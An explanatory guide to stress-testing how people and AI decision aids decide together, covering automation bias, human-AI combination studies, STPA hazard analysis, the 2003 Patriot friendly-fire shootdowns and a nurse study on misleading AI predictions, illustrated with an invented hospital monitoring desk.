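# Stress testing human-AI decision structures

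## What a human-AI decision structure is and why it needs a stress test

A human-AI decision structure is the arrangement by which people and an AI system reach a decision together. It sets who judges first, what information each side has, how long each has to judge, and who may override whom. It also includes a fallback for when the AI or its data fail. A radiologist who reads a scan next to a model's suggestion and a bank clerk who sees only the payments that a fraud filter has held back both work within such structures. *A Survey on Human-AI Collaboration with Large Foundation Models* (2024) classifies these arrangements by who starts the action, who supports, who makes the final decision, and when control passes from one to the other. Two hospitals with the same model and equally good staff can still have quite different structures.

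A stress test deliberately imposes a difficult condition on the structure and measures whether it still delivers its protected function, the outcome that must not fail. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) built such a test for people who take advice from an AI. Liu argues that a score means little unless the tester also reports the protected function, the baseline (here, performance before the trouble began), exactly what went wrong with the AI, and how long the observation lasted.

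In an invented example, nurses at a central hospital desk monitor the pulse, oxygen level and blood pressure of 400 patients on several wards, and a model estimates each patient's risk of sudden deterioration. The protected function is recognising emergencies in time to treat them.

### Four common forms

In the most studied form, the AI advises and a person decides. At the invented desk, the model marks a patient as high or low risk, and the nurse decides whether to call a doctor. For this to work, she must notice when the advice is wrong about a particular patient before she acts on it. Whether the person or the AI answers first affects this. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) distinguishes an AI-first workflow, where the recommendation comes at the start, from a human-first one, where the person commits to a provisional answer before seeing it. Earlier experiments found that people were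 faster and more confident when they saw the AI's answer first, and less likely to follow its errors when they had answered first. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) also describes systems that provide information without a recommendation, and systems that respond only when asked.

When the AI decides and a person approves, the model drafts the complete order, such as a transfer to intensive care, and the nurse confirms or rejects it. She starts from a finished decision, often with a summary in front of her instead of the readings. She has to spot a bad order before she confirms it or, if the software treats no response as approval, before the countdown ends. She also has to notice any patient the model has missed, with no order to prompt her.

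In some structures, the AI acts and a person monitors it. For example, a model adjusts an infusion pump without asking the nurse, but she can step in. She must notice a problem, understand it and act between the first visible sign and the moment the harm becomes irreversible. If a wrong pump setting becomes dangerous after four minutes, the display shows it after one, and she needs two to work out what is happening, she has one minute left to act.

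Finally, the AI may sort cases so that people see only some of them. The model ranks the 400 patients and shows the nurse the 40 with the highest scores. She can check those 40, but however attentive she is, she cannot notice an emergency among the other 360. Somebody therefore has to check what the model left out, through samples of the hidden cases or reports from the wards, often enough to catch a fault before it has harmed many patients. In a related design, called deferral, the model decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, point out that under deferral only one of the two produces the final judgement on any given case. This means that neither can correct the other on that case.

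### Following the machine too much, or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. It leads people to follow a wrong instruction despite visible evidence against it, or to overlook an event because the machine raised no alarm. A tester can't count the tendency itself, but can count the cases in which people follow the AI when it is wrong (overreliance) or reject it when it is right (underreliance).

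Campagner and colleagues show how to do that count. For each case, the tester records whether the person's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision were right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. The pattern right, wrong, wrong is the clearest form of overreliance, because the person had the right answer and gave it up after seeing the AI's wrong one. The pattern wrong, right, wrong is underreliance, because the person started with a wrong answer and rejected the AI's correct one.

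Relying too little on AI can be as large an error as relying on it too much, though public discussion tends to focus on overreliance. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, reanalysed the answers that 643 online workers gave to exam questions with a chatbot's help. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. But according to the model that Kong and colleagues fitted to the data, the workers gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight that an ideally rational person would have given it.

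Making people less likely to follow wrong AI recommendations can also make them more likely to reject correct ones. In an art-judgement study that Liu reanalysed, the participants who did best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was correct. A fair test has to include both correct and wrong recommendations, because someone who ignores every recommendation will pass any test that contains only wrong ones.

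### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument for why people struggle in these roles comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

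Taking over requires manual skill and a working knowledge of the plant, and both fade without use. An expert operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. The operator takes over when something is already wrong, and so needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. She also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would build this picture by coming into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. An operator who must act at once has to act on minimal information.

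Monitoring is no easier. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Checking the machine's decisions is harder still. If the plant installed the computer because it decides faster and on more factors than the operator can, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The last of her ironies is that the most reliable automation may require the most training, because it gives people the fewest occasions to practise.

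Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies of operators rather than running her own trial, and the half-hour limit applies to watching a quiet display, not to reading recommendations. The mechanism still carries over. It applies most directly to structures where the AI acts and a person monitors, but people also lose practice when a model filters out the routine cases. A test on staff who worked unaided until last month will therefore probably overstate how well the structure will work two years later. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the same criticism, that a solution can enlarge its problem, to the usual remedies of training, procedures and design.

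### How combinations have performed

Many experiments have tested whether people and AI do better together. The standard summary is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report results on the same task for people alone, the AI alone, and the two combined. The meta-analysis puts accuracy, error and quality scores on one scale using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

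The human-AI combinations did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better in that experiment, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, an organisation free to choose would have scored higher by using the stronger of the two alone. Many organisations don't have that choice, for legal, safety or other reasons, so the comparison with people alone is still the relevant one for them.

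The effect varied with the type of task and, most of all, with whether people or the AI performed better alone. On tasks where participants chose among fixed options, combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). On tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes it was not distinguishable from zero. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

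One set of experiments included two tasks with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%). In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and people using the AI were 69% accurate, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were 81% accurate and people using the AI were 90% accurate, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. The data fit this hypothesis but don't prove it.

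In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after the AI's input, so few used any of the other three decision structures. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23, taken alone, showed no overall effect.

These were mostly systems from before the spread of generative AI. The same team has since published a successor, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI. It draws on almost entirely new studies, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. Combinations again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the effect sizes allow the second comparison. Results were better where people and AI divided the work into separate parts, but the analysis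 was exploratory and cannot show that dividing the work was the cause. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and human audits covered only 30 papers at each stage, so the details are less certain than the direction of the results.

### Why separate tests do not predict the pair

Suppose the invented desk faces 100 emergencies. Working alone, nurses would recognise 80 of them and the model would recognise 90. When the nurse and the model agree, the nurse keeps that answer. How many emergencies will they recognise together?

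The two scores don't determine how well the nurses will do with the model's help. If the nurses and the model miss entirely different patients, they are both right on 70 and disagree on 30. The nurses will then recognise anywhere from 70 patients, if they choose the wrong answer in every disagreement, to all 100, if they always choose the right one. If instead the ten patients the model misses are all among the twenty the nurses miss, both are right on 80 and they disagree on only ten, so the result must lie between 80 and 90. The outcome depends on how much the errors overlap and on what people do when they and the model disagree. Testing the model and the staff separately measures neither.

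Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for combining two well-calibrated probability estimates, such as a person's and an AI's, into one yes-or-no decision will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless the rule in effect always defers to the same one. Avoiding this without always deferring to one of them requires information from outside the rule about where each tends to err.

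A better model does not guarantee a better pair either. Kong and colleagues examine a person who treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own when some of it is shared. At the desk, a faulty pulse sensor would alarm both the nurse and the model, and she would take the model's alarm as confirmation. In their mathematical model, a more capable AI can make her less accurate if she trusts it fully and more than half of its evidence is also hers, because she counts more evidence twice. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that clinicians corrected the algorithm less when it was much stronger than they were, and the gain from combining the two could disappear.

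*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), whose data Kong and colleagues reanalysed, provides the most direct evidence. Online workers answered 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and some in conversation with one of two language models. The team also tested each model alone. Alone, the models differed by 25 percentage points in accuracy. When people used them, the gap shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if people had tried the question first. Some users left out information the model needed, and some caught its mistakes, which were more frequent with the weaker model. Chang and colleagues then tried to predict the accuracy of person plus AI on each question from the accuracy of each alone. Their predictions correlated with the results at only 0.55 to 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

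Both models date from 2024 and stronger ones have long since replaced them, so the sizes of these gaps will have changed, but the arithmetic of the hundred emergencies still holds. Separate tests are still useful as a quick and cheap screen. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) defends them for that purpose but insists that they answer a different question from a test of the team. Learning how the desk performs requires testing the desk itself, under the conditions most likely to make it fail.

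Five stressors cover most of those conditions. Ambiguity means the evidence supports more than one answer, so neither the person nor the AI has firm grounds for correcting the other. Time pressure leaves a person less time to notice, check and override an error. Degraded input means failing sensors, missing data or a model that has become less accurate, sometimes with no warning to the operator. Disagreement between the person and the AI shows whose answer prevails and whether it is the right one. High volume leads people to give each decision less attention or leave some waiting.

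## Mapping the structure and setting the pass marks

Before applying any of these stressors, a tester needs an accurate description of the decision structure and a set of results that count as a pass. Official procedures are a poor substitute for the description because people often don't follow them.

### Drawing the map

The map starts with a list of decisions, including easily forgotten ones such as leaving a patient alone or closing an alert. For each decision, the tester records:

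- who or what makes it, and who judges first
- what information each side has at that moment
- how much time there is, and when the clock starts
- who may override it, by what action, and what happens if nobody responds
- who can escalate it, and to whom
- what the fallback is, and who starts it

In the invented example, the test covers the advisory form of the monitoring desk, with one nurse on duty. The software opens a case when a patient's readings change enough to need a review, which happens six times an hour on average. The model attaches a risk score to each case. The nurse needs five minutes per case on average, so cases take about half of her time.

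The tester fills in the map once from the written procedure and a second time from observation. That means sitting at the desk on day and night shifts, reading the software's time logs, and asking nurses to talk through recent cases in which they disagreed with the score. At the invented desk, the two versions differ in every row:

| | Written procedure | Observed practice |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The nurse reads the vital signs, then the score | The score is at the top of the screen, so she sees it first |
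| Information | Six hours of readings per patient | The screen opens on the latest reading, and she rarely opens the rest |
| Time | 30 minutes from the moment the case opens | Nurses count from the moment they start on it |
| Override | The nurse may set aside any score | She must type a reason to set aside a high score, but not a low one |
| Escalation | She calls the duty doctor | She phones the ward, and the ward decides whether to call the doctor |
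| Fallback | Wards take readings by hand and phone them in | The night shift has no list of ward numbers |

Some of these differences change what the test measures. The order on the screen turns a human-first workflow into an AI-first one, and the typing makes a wrong high score easier to follow than to reject. The test should use the observed version because patients depend on it. If the hospital prefers the written version, it should change the practice before testing.

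### From hazards to test cases

The map describes how the desk works. To find out how it could fail, a tester can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding dangerous interactions in systems of people, software and equipment. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that the method is meant to cover accidents in which every component works as specified, such as the crash of a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012. Because of a soft touchdown and a crosswind, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the software kept the thrust reversers locked. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed as usual and applied high engine power to stop faster, which accelerated the aircraft into a highway embankment.

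The first of STPA's four steps is to name the losses and hazards. A loss is anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a patient's death. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. At the desk, one hazard is that a deteriorating patient goes without treatment. "The nurse overlooks an alarm" is a possible cause of that hazard, and listing causes at this stage makes it easy to miss others. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint, which is a condition the system must satisfy. Here, the constraint is that a deteriorating patient must receive treatment in time.

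The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs what. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. Each controller, human or automatic, has rules for deciding and a process model, which is its beliefs about the current state of whatever it controls. The Tupolev pilots' process model included the belief that the reversers had deployed. The diagram "does not assume obedience", so an arrow shows only that someone can send an instruction, not that anyone will follow it.

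Leveson and Thomas derive the necessary feedback from each controller's responsibilities. If the nurse is responsible for ignoring the score when the data feed freezes, she has to know that the feed has frozen, so she needs to see the time of the last reading. If the screen doesn't show that time, the tester has found a fault before running any trials.

The third step is to list unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because someone fails to take it, takes it when it does harm, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Every entry must state the real situation that makes the action unsafe, rather than what the controller believes the situation to be. The fourth step is to write causal scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. Other scenarios cover correct actions that have no effect, as when the nurse calls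 a doctor but the message never arrives.

Leveson and Thomas list test cases among the uses of these scenarios. The conversion is fairly mechanical. The situation in the unsafe action becomes the starting state of the test, the cause becomes the stressor, and the action is what the tester records. The constraint supplies the pass mark. For the invented desk, this produces cases such as these:

| Unsafe action | Scenario | Test case |
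|---|---|---|
| **Not taken:** the nurse calls no doctor for a patient whose oxygen is falling | The model gives a low score, and she looks no further | Attach a low score to a recorded emergency with a clear decline, and record whether she calls |
| **Harmful when taken:** she calls the only doctor away from an emergency to a stable patient | A loose sensor produces a false drop and a high score | Replay a loose-sensor recording alongside an emergency, and record where she sends the doctor |
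| **Too late:** she calls after the patient has waited 40 minutes | Several cases open together, and she takes them in order of arrival | Open ten cases at once with the emergency last, and time the call |
| **Stopped too soon:** she ends the fallback while the feed is still frozen | One value refreshes, and the feed looks live | Freeze the feed, refresh one value, and record whether she goes back to the score |

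A bare list of causes, such as "sensor failure" or "high workload", would not show how they combine. In the second row, the loose sensor causes harm only because there is one doctor and a real emergency elsewhere.

Analysts using STPA deliberately ignore how likely each scenario is, and they include scenarios even when a safeguard exists. The analysis therefore identifies what to test, but measuring how often nurses catch the problem requires the test itself. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more, but Leveson developed the theory behind it, so that claim needs independent support. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) does include STPA among its test-planning methods.

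### Who can back up whom

Many safeguards in a decision structure consist of one party catching another's mistake. Interdependence analysis examines each of these links. For every task, the tester asks who else could do or check it, and what they would need.

IJtsma and Hargis (2025), in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, describe an agent's role in a task by three attributes: competency (it can do the task), authority (it has permission) and responsibility (it answers for the result). A backup can fail because it lacks any one of the three. At the desk, the model may be able to recognise an emergency that the nurse has missed, but it has no authority to call a doctor. The senior nurse on another floor has that authority but can't see the screen.

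A useful backup also needs its own information. The nurse can correct a wrong score if she has the patient's readings and time to look at them. But when the feed freezes, she and the model both have the same old numbers, so neither can correct the other. This is a common-mode failure, in which one fault causes errors in several parts of a system at once. Only the ward staff can catch it by looking at the patient, and only if somebody phones them.

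Backing each other up also takes effort, and IJtsma and Hargis count monitoring, informing and redirecting one another as part of the job. They criticise Coactive Design, an earlier method of interdependence analysis, for leaving this work out and for being hard to apply to large teams. Their alternative represents tasks and information as a network and simulates how the coordination work rises and falls over time. They intend it for comparing early designs, not for verification, so it can suggest where a backup may be overloaded but can't replace a trial. A simpler check will often be enough for the desk. If confirming one reading with a ward takes four minutes, the nurse cannot do it for every case in a busy hour, even if the procedure requires it.

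### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. A person could have stopped the launch in both cases. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator halts it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) notes that the operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the laboratory's review of the shootdowns.

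The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading towards them. They sent an electronic identification request, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired.

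The symbol was wrong. The software's criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The missing reply added little evidence because it was already one of those criteria, so the crew's check largely repeated the software's.

On paper, the aircraft had several other protections:

- Battalion headquarters could have supplied a wider picture of the airspace. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its only contact was by radio through a neighbouring battery.
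- The battery could have sent a second, unencrypted identification request, which all coalition aircraft could answer. Nobody had loaded the codes, and the inquiry thought the missing links to headquarters might have contributed to this.
- The Tornado's crew could have followed the procedure for a failed identification system. The inquiry concluded that theirs had a fault they did not know about, most likely a power failure that gave no cockpit warning.

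The inquiry also found that if the battery had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. That training suits a heavy missile attack. This war had nine ballistic missile engagements amid some 41,000 coalition flights, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US military. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, and the Board called for more operator control.

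Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide, while the British inquiry says they had one minute. The two sources may be measuring from different starting points, so a map should record when each time limit begins. Even with a full minute, the crew would have had little to check, because they had a wrong symbol, no reply and no wider picture.

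A compliance audit would have missed all this, because the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the US military's own investigation (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

The second shootdown followed an attempt to strengthen the veto. According to Hawley's 2017 account, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready allowed it to fire immediately. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

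In STPA terms, the officer's process model was wrong about the mode, and the order was unsafe only because the batteries were in automatic mode. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. Hawley argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. His is a personal account rather than an official finding, but it identifies a test that someone could have run in advance by giving that order with the batteries in automatic mode.

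McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, examined the Tornado case with CAST, a method that applies the theory behind STPA to past accidents. For each human decision, the analyst asks what the person knew, what information was missing, and why the choice made sense at the time. The analyst also examines how the structure changed over the years before the accident. Hawley recalls that the original guidance for Patriot in the 1980s was not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it while reducing crews' training and experience. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that some of the skills operators needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of focusing on ballistic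 missiles. Bainbridge had described this loss of skill twenty years earlier.

Earlier tests had exposed part of the problem. Hawley's 2007 report describes a series of operational tests in which the software misclassified aircraft and missiles. The Army assumed operators would compensate but never tested that assumption.

The pattern partly recurred when the Army tested improved software in 2006. The test unit completed its training events without meeting its performance objectives, and friendly-fire incidents were still frequent in the test itself. Yet the request to release the software mostly ignored the human performance problems. A pass mark for crew and software together, written before the test, would have made those results much harder to dismiss.

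### Four pass marks for the desk

There is no standard set of pass marks to copy. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that its measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet mature, and it leaves out decision aids that take no physical action, which would exclude the monitoring desk. The people responsible for the protected function therefore have to choose the marks, based on how much harm they can accept. For the invented desk, they choose four:

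- **(a)** When the score is right, the nurse recognises at least 90% of emergencies.
- **(b)** When the score is wrong, she does no more than 5 percentage points worse than unaided nurses.
- **(c)** She decides at least 90% of cases within 30 minutes.
- **(d)** When the data feed freezes, she notices within 10 minutes.

Each mark needs a baseline, because the same result can mean success or failure depending on how nurses do without the AI. For (a) and (b), the baseline has to come from the same cases, or closely matched ones. In the previous section's example, unaided nurses recognised 80 of the hundred emergencies and the model recognised 90. If they missed entirely different patients, unaided nurses would recognise 70 of the 90 emergencies that the model scored correctly, or 78%, and reaching 90% would be a large gain. If the nurses also missed every patient the model missed, they would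 recognise 80 of those 90, or 89%, and reaching 90% would be a gain of about one percentage point.

The effect on (b) is greater. In the first situation, unaided nurses recognise all ten emergencies that the model misses, so a nurse with the score must recognise at least 95% of such cases to pass. In the second, unaided nurses recognise none of the ten, so any result would pass. The tester therefore needs cases that the model scores wrongly but unaided nurses usually get right. The tester also needs a baseline for false alarms, because a nurse who called a doctor for every patient would recognise every emergency.

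For (c), the baseline shows whether a delay comes from the AI or from the staffing. If the desk decides 97% of cases in time without the score and 91% with it, it passes, but the score is slowing the nurse down. If it decides only 85% in time without the score, the hospital may need a second nurse. The tester should measure this at the normal six cases an hour before raising the load, because waiting times can grow much faster than the number of cases.

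For (d), the tester stages the same freeze for nurses working without the score, to see whether having the score makes nurses slower to notice. The tester also counts how often nurses report a freeze when the feed is working, because a nurse who reported freezes constantly would pass without noticing the real one.

The hospital must fix the marks before the test because each one involves a choice that could turn a failing result into a pass. Someone disappointed by 86% on (a) could decide that a few of the missed patients were not really emergencies. They could reclassify a borderline score as right on (b). For (c), they could start the clock when the nurse opens the case, leaving out the time it spent waiting. For (d), they could count a puzzled look at the screen as noticing, although patients are unprotected until the nurse stops using the old readings and starts the fallback.

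The written marks therefore need to include these definitions, the list of cases, the correct answer for each and the number of trials, which depends on how certain the hospital needs to be. Someone outside the project should hold a dated copy. If a mark proves to be badly chosen, the hospital can change it for the next test, but it should still report this test's results against the original mark.

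## Testing people with AI advice that ranges from right to wrong

Mark (a) measures how the nurse does with patients the model scores correctly, and mark (b) with patients it scores wrongly, so the test needs plenty of both. If the model scores 95% of emergencies correctly, 100 emergencies drawn at random will include only about five wrong scores, too few to judge the nurse on (b). The tester therefore has to choose cases according to how well the model does on them.

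Joint Activity Testing is a method built around that choice. The Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory (CSEL) at Ohio State University has developed it since 2020 and had used it in four fields by October 2021, according to CSEL's *Joint Activity Testing*. "Joint activity" is any task to which more than one agent, human or machine, contributes. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe the method as measuring how people and machine perform together as the challenge increases. Testing has commonly concentrated on the technology's own performance and reliability, not on how it fits in with its operators, as Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) observe in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*.

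### Choosing the cases

The tester starts with past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows, runs the model on each, and sorts the patients by how close the model's risk score was to the actual outcome. For a patient who turned out to have an emergency, a score of 90% is good, 50% is middling and 10% is badly misleading. For a stable patient, the order is reversed. The test needs both kinds of patient to expose false alarms as well as missed emergencies.

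The cases should also range from easy to hard for people working unaided, and for mark (b) they must include some that nurses usually get right and the model gets wrong. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, mention marathon runners, whose resting heart rate can be below the alarm threshold at many hospitals. A nurse who knows her patient runs marathons can discount the alarm, but a model without that fact may report a high risk. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a hypothetical case of the opposite error, in which a patient's heart rate climbs slowly over several hours, the dashboard marks him as low risk, and the nurse moves on to other patients.

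People then judge the cases with and without the AI. At the invented desk, half the nurses would judge the first patient with the model's score and half without it, and the groups would swap for the next patient. This gives every case its own baseline, and no nurse has to judge the same patient twice, when remembering her first answer could affect her second.

### Reading performance against challenge

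The tester plots performance on the vertical axis against challenge on the horizontal axis, with one line for people alone and one for each version of the AI display. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page that promotes the method to industry, calls this a Joint Performance Graph.

Suppose that the hospital is choosing between two screen designs for the desk, and that the challenge is how far the model underestimates a real emergency. These invented figures give the share of emergencies that nurses recognise:

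| Model's score for a real emergency | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses without the score | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Nurses with design A | 95% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 66% |
| Nurses with design B | 97% | 96% | 95% | 79% | 40% |

Both designs average 81.4% over the five columns, slightly better than with no score. On the plot, Design A's line slopes down by five to eight points at each step, while Design B's is almost flat for two steps and then drops by 16 points and by 39. Engineers call a system brittle if it performs well up to some limit and collapses beyond it. The opposite quality is graceful extensibility, which a plenary lecture listed by the IEEE Control Systems Society describes as the capacity to stretch at the boundaries when challenges arise. The lecture's examples of brittle collapse include the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

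Design B does better than design A in every column except the last, so a tester who stopped at scores of 30% would have recommended B. But with A, the nurses' results get worse early enough for the hospital to notice a problem while most patients are still safe, whereas with B nothing looks wrong until the score is badly misleading.

The tester has to fix the order of the cases before anyone sees the results. If the tester ranked the cases afterwards by how badly people did, the line would slope downwards regardless of what the AI contributed.

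A second plot should show time, because people can sometimes maintain their accuracy by working more slowly. If misleading scores led the nurse at the desk to spend 12 minutes on each case instead of five, she might still recognise 80% of emergencies. But the six cases she usually gets each hour would take her 72 minutes, so she would fall behind, and the accuracy plot alone would not show it.

Morey and Rayo also intend the plots to help testers anticipate situations they haven't tested. The promotional page goes further and advertises "predictions beyond test conditions". Design B is a reason for caution. Someone who had tested it only down to a score of 50% would have seen results of 97%, 96% and 95%, and might reasonably have expected 94% and 93% next, but the actual figures in the example are 79% and 40%. A smooth line can end just before a sudden drop, so it is safer to test the worst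 advice the model could plausibly give than to extrapolate to it.

### The nurse study

The laboratory's largest published test appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. Morey and colleagues report that 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 historical intensive-care cases. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) adds that the students were mostly undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and that the setting was remote patient monitoring, much like the invented desk.

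Every case came with a display of the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. The participants saw it in one of four conditions:

- with no help from the AI
- with a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- with AI annotations that highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition
- with both the prediction and the annotations

They rated their concern about each patient on a scale from 1 to 10. (The university's release gives the scale as 0 to 10.) Higher concern for emergencies and lower concern for the other patients counted as better performance.

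The participants did 53% to 67% better than without the AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

These figures express the change in the nurses' concern relative to how well the nurses told emergencies from non-emergencies without the AI, according to a chart caption in the AI Frontiers version of the article. They are not shares of patients, so a result 100% worse does not mean that the nurses missed every emergency or missed twice as many. Suppose that unaided nurses rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for stable patients, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement would raise the rating for an emergency by 1.8 points, to 8.8. A result 100% worse would lower it by three points, to 4, the rating that unaided nurses would give to a stable patient.

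The caption could also mean that the gap changed by those percentages, so a loss of 100% would leave no gap. On either reading, the most misleading predictions removed roughly all of the nurses' ability to tell the two groups apart. Morey and colleagues report that in these cases nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and non-emergencies for emergencies.

Wrong advice hurt the nurses' performance more than right advice helped it, but the choice of cases may explain part of the difference. The algorithm struggled with some patients whom unaided nurses assessed easily, and on those patients advice could worsen the nurses' performance much more than improve it. The result therefore can't support a general rule that wrong advice does twice as much harm as right advice does good. It does show that the strengths of nurses and an algorithm may not combine, even when they look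 complementary. The nurses had the evidence on screen to correct the algorithm in these cases, but they mostly did not.

Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even where the highlighted data did not support the predicted outcome. In the university's release, Rayo said this was because the prediction appeared as a solid red bar and overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. Annotations shown without a prediction helped and misled participants in a similar way to predictions, but less strongly.

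Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by assertiveness, meaning how strongly the technology intrudes on a person's judgement. Showing data neutrally is near the bottom of the scale, followed by highlighting, recommending, interrupting, stopping the person's work and taking over. They argue that assertive but misleading displays can substantially degrade performance, and recommend the least assertive display that is sufficient for the task. An AI that picks out the relevant readings is also making an inference by their criteria, which would explain why annotations alone could mislead too. The ranking comes from a review of 120 articles and the comments of 21 practitioners. Two of its three authors also worked on the nurse study, so the ranking helps to interpret that study's result but does not independently confirm it.

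For the invented desk, this means putting the patient's readings beside the score is a weak safeguard against a wrong score. The hospital could test a version that highlights readings and gives no score. That version would probably help less when the model is right and do less harm when it is wrong, so the choice would depend on how often the model is wrong.

Morey and colleagues also conclude that the AI changed how people thought about the patient, and that neither laziness nor a conscious decision to defer to it caused the effect. Their follow-up analyses suggest that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. This explanation is harder to establish than the effect itself, because comparing judgements made with and without the AI doesn't show whether a nurse gave up a correct answer or never formed one. Distinguishing the two requires recording a first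 judgement before the advice appears.

### How an average hides the harm

Suppose that the invented hospital follows 1,000 emergencies, of which unaided nurses would recognise 80% in either row below:

| | Emergencies | Recognised without the score | Recognised with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 950 | 80% | 93% |
| Model is wrong | 50 | 80% | 65% |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 91.6% |

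The last figure is the weighted average, 0.95 × 93% + 0.05 × 65%. It is a large improvement, and a hospital that had set a single mark of 90% for all emergencies would approve the desk. The desk passes mark (a) from the previous section, with 93%, but fails mark (b), because a wrong score makes nurses do 15 percentage points worse than unaided nurses, and the limit is five.

The average depends little on the second row. If nurses recognised none of the 50 emergencies that the model missed, the overall figure would still be 88.4%, more than eight points above the baseline. Given the figures in the table, the average would fall below that of nurses working alone only if the model were wrong about more than 46% of emergencies.

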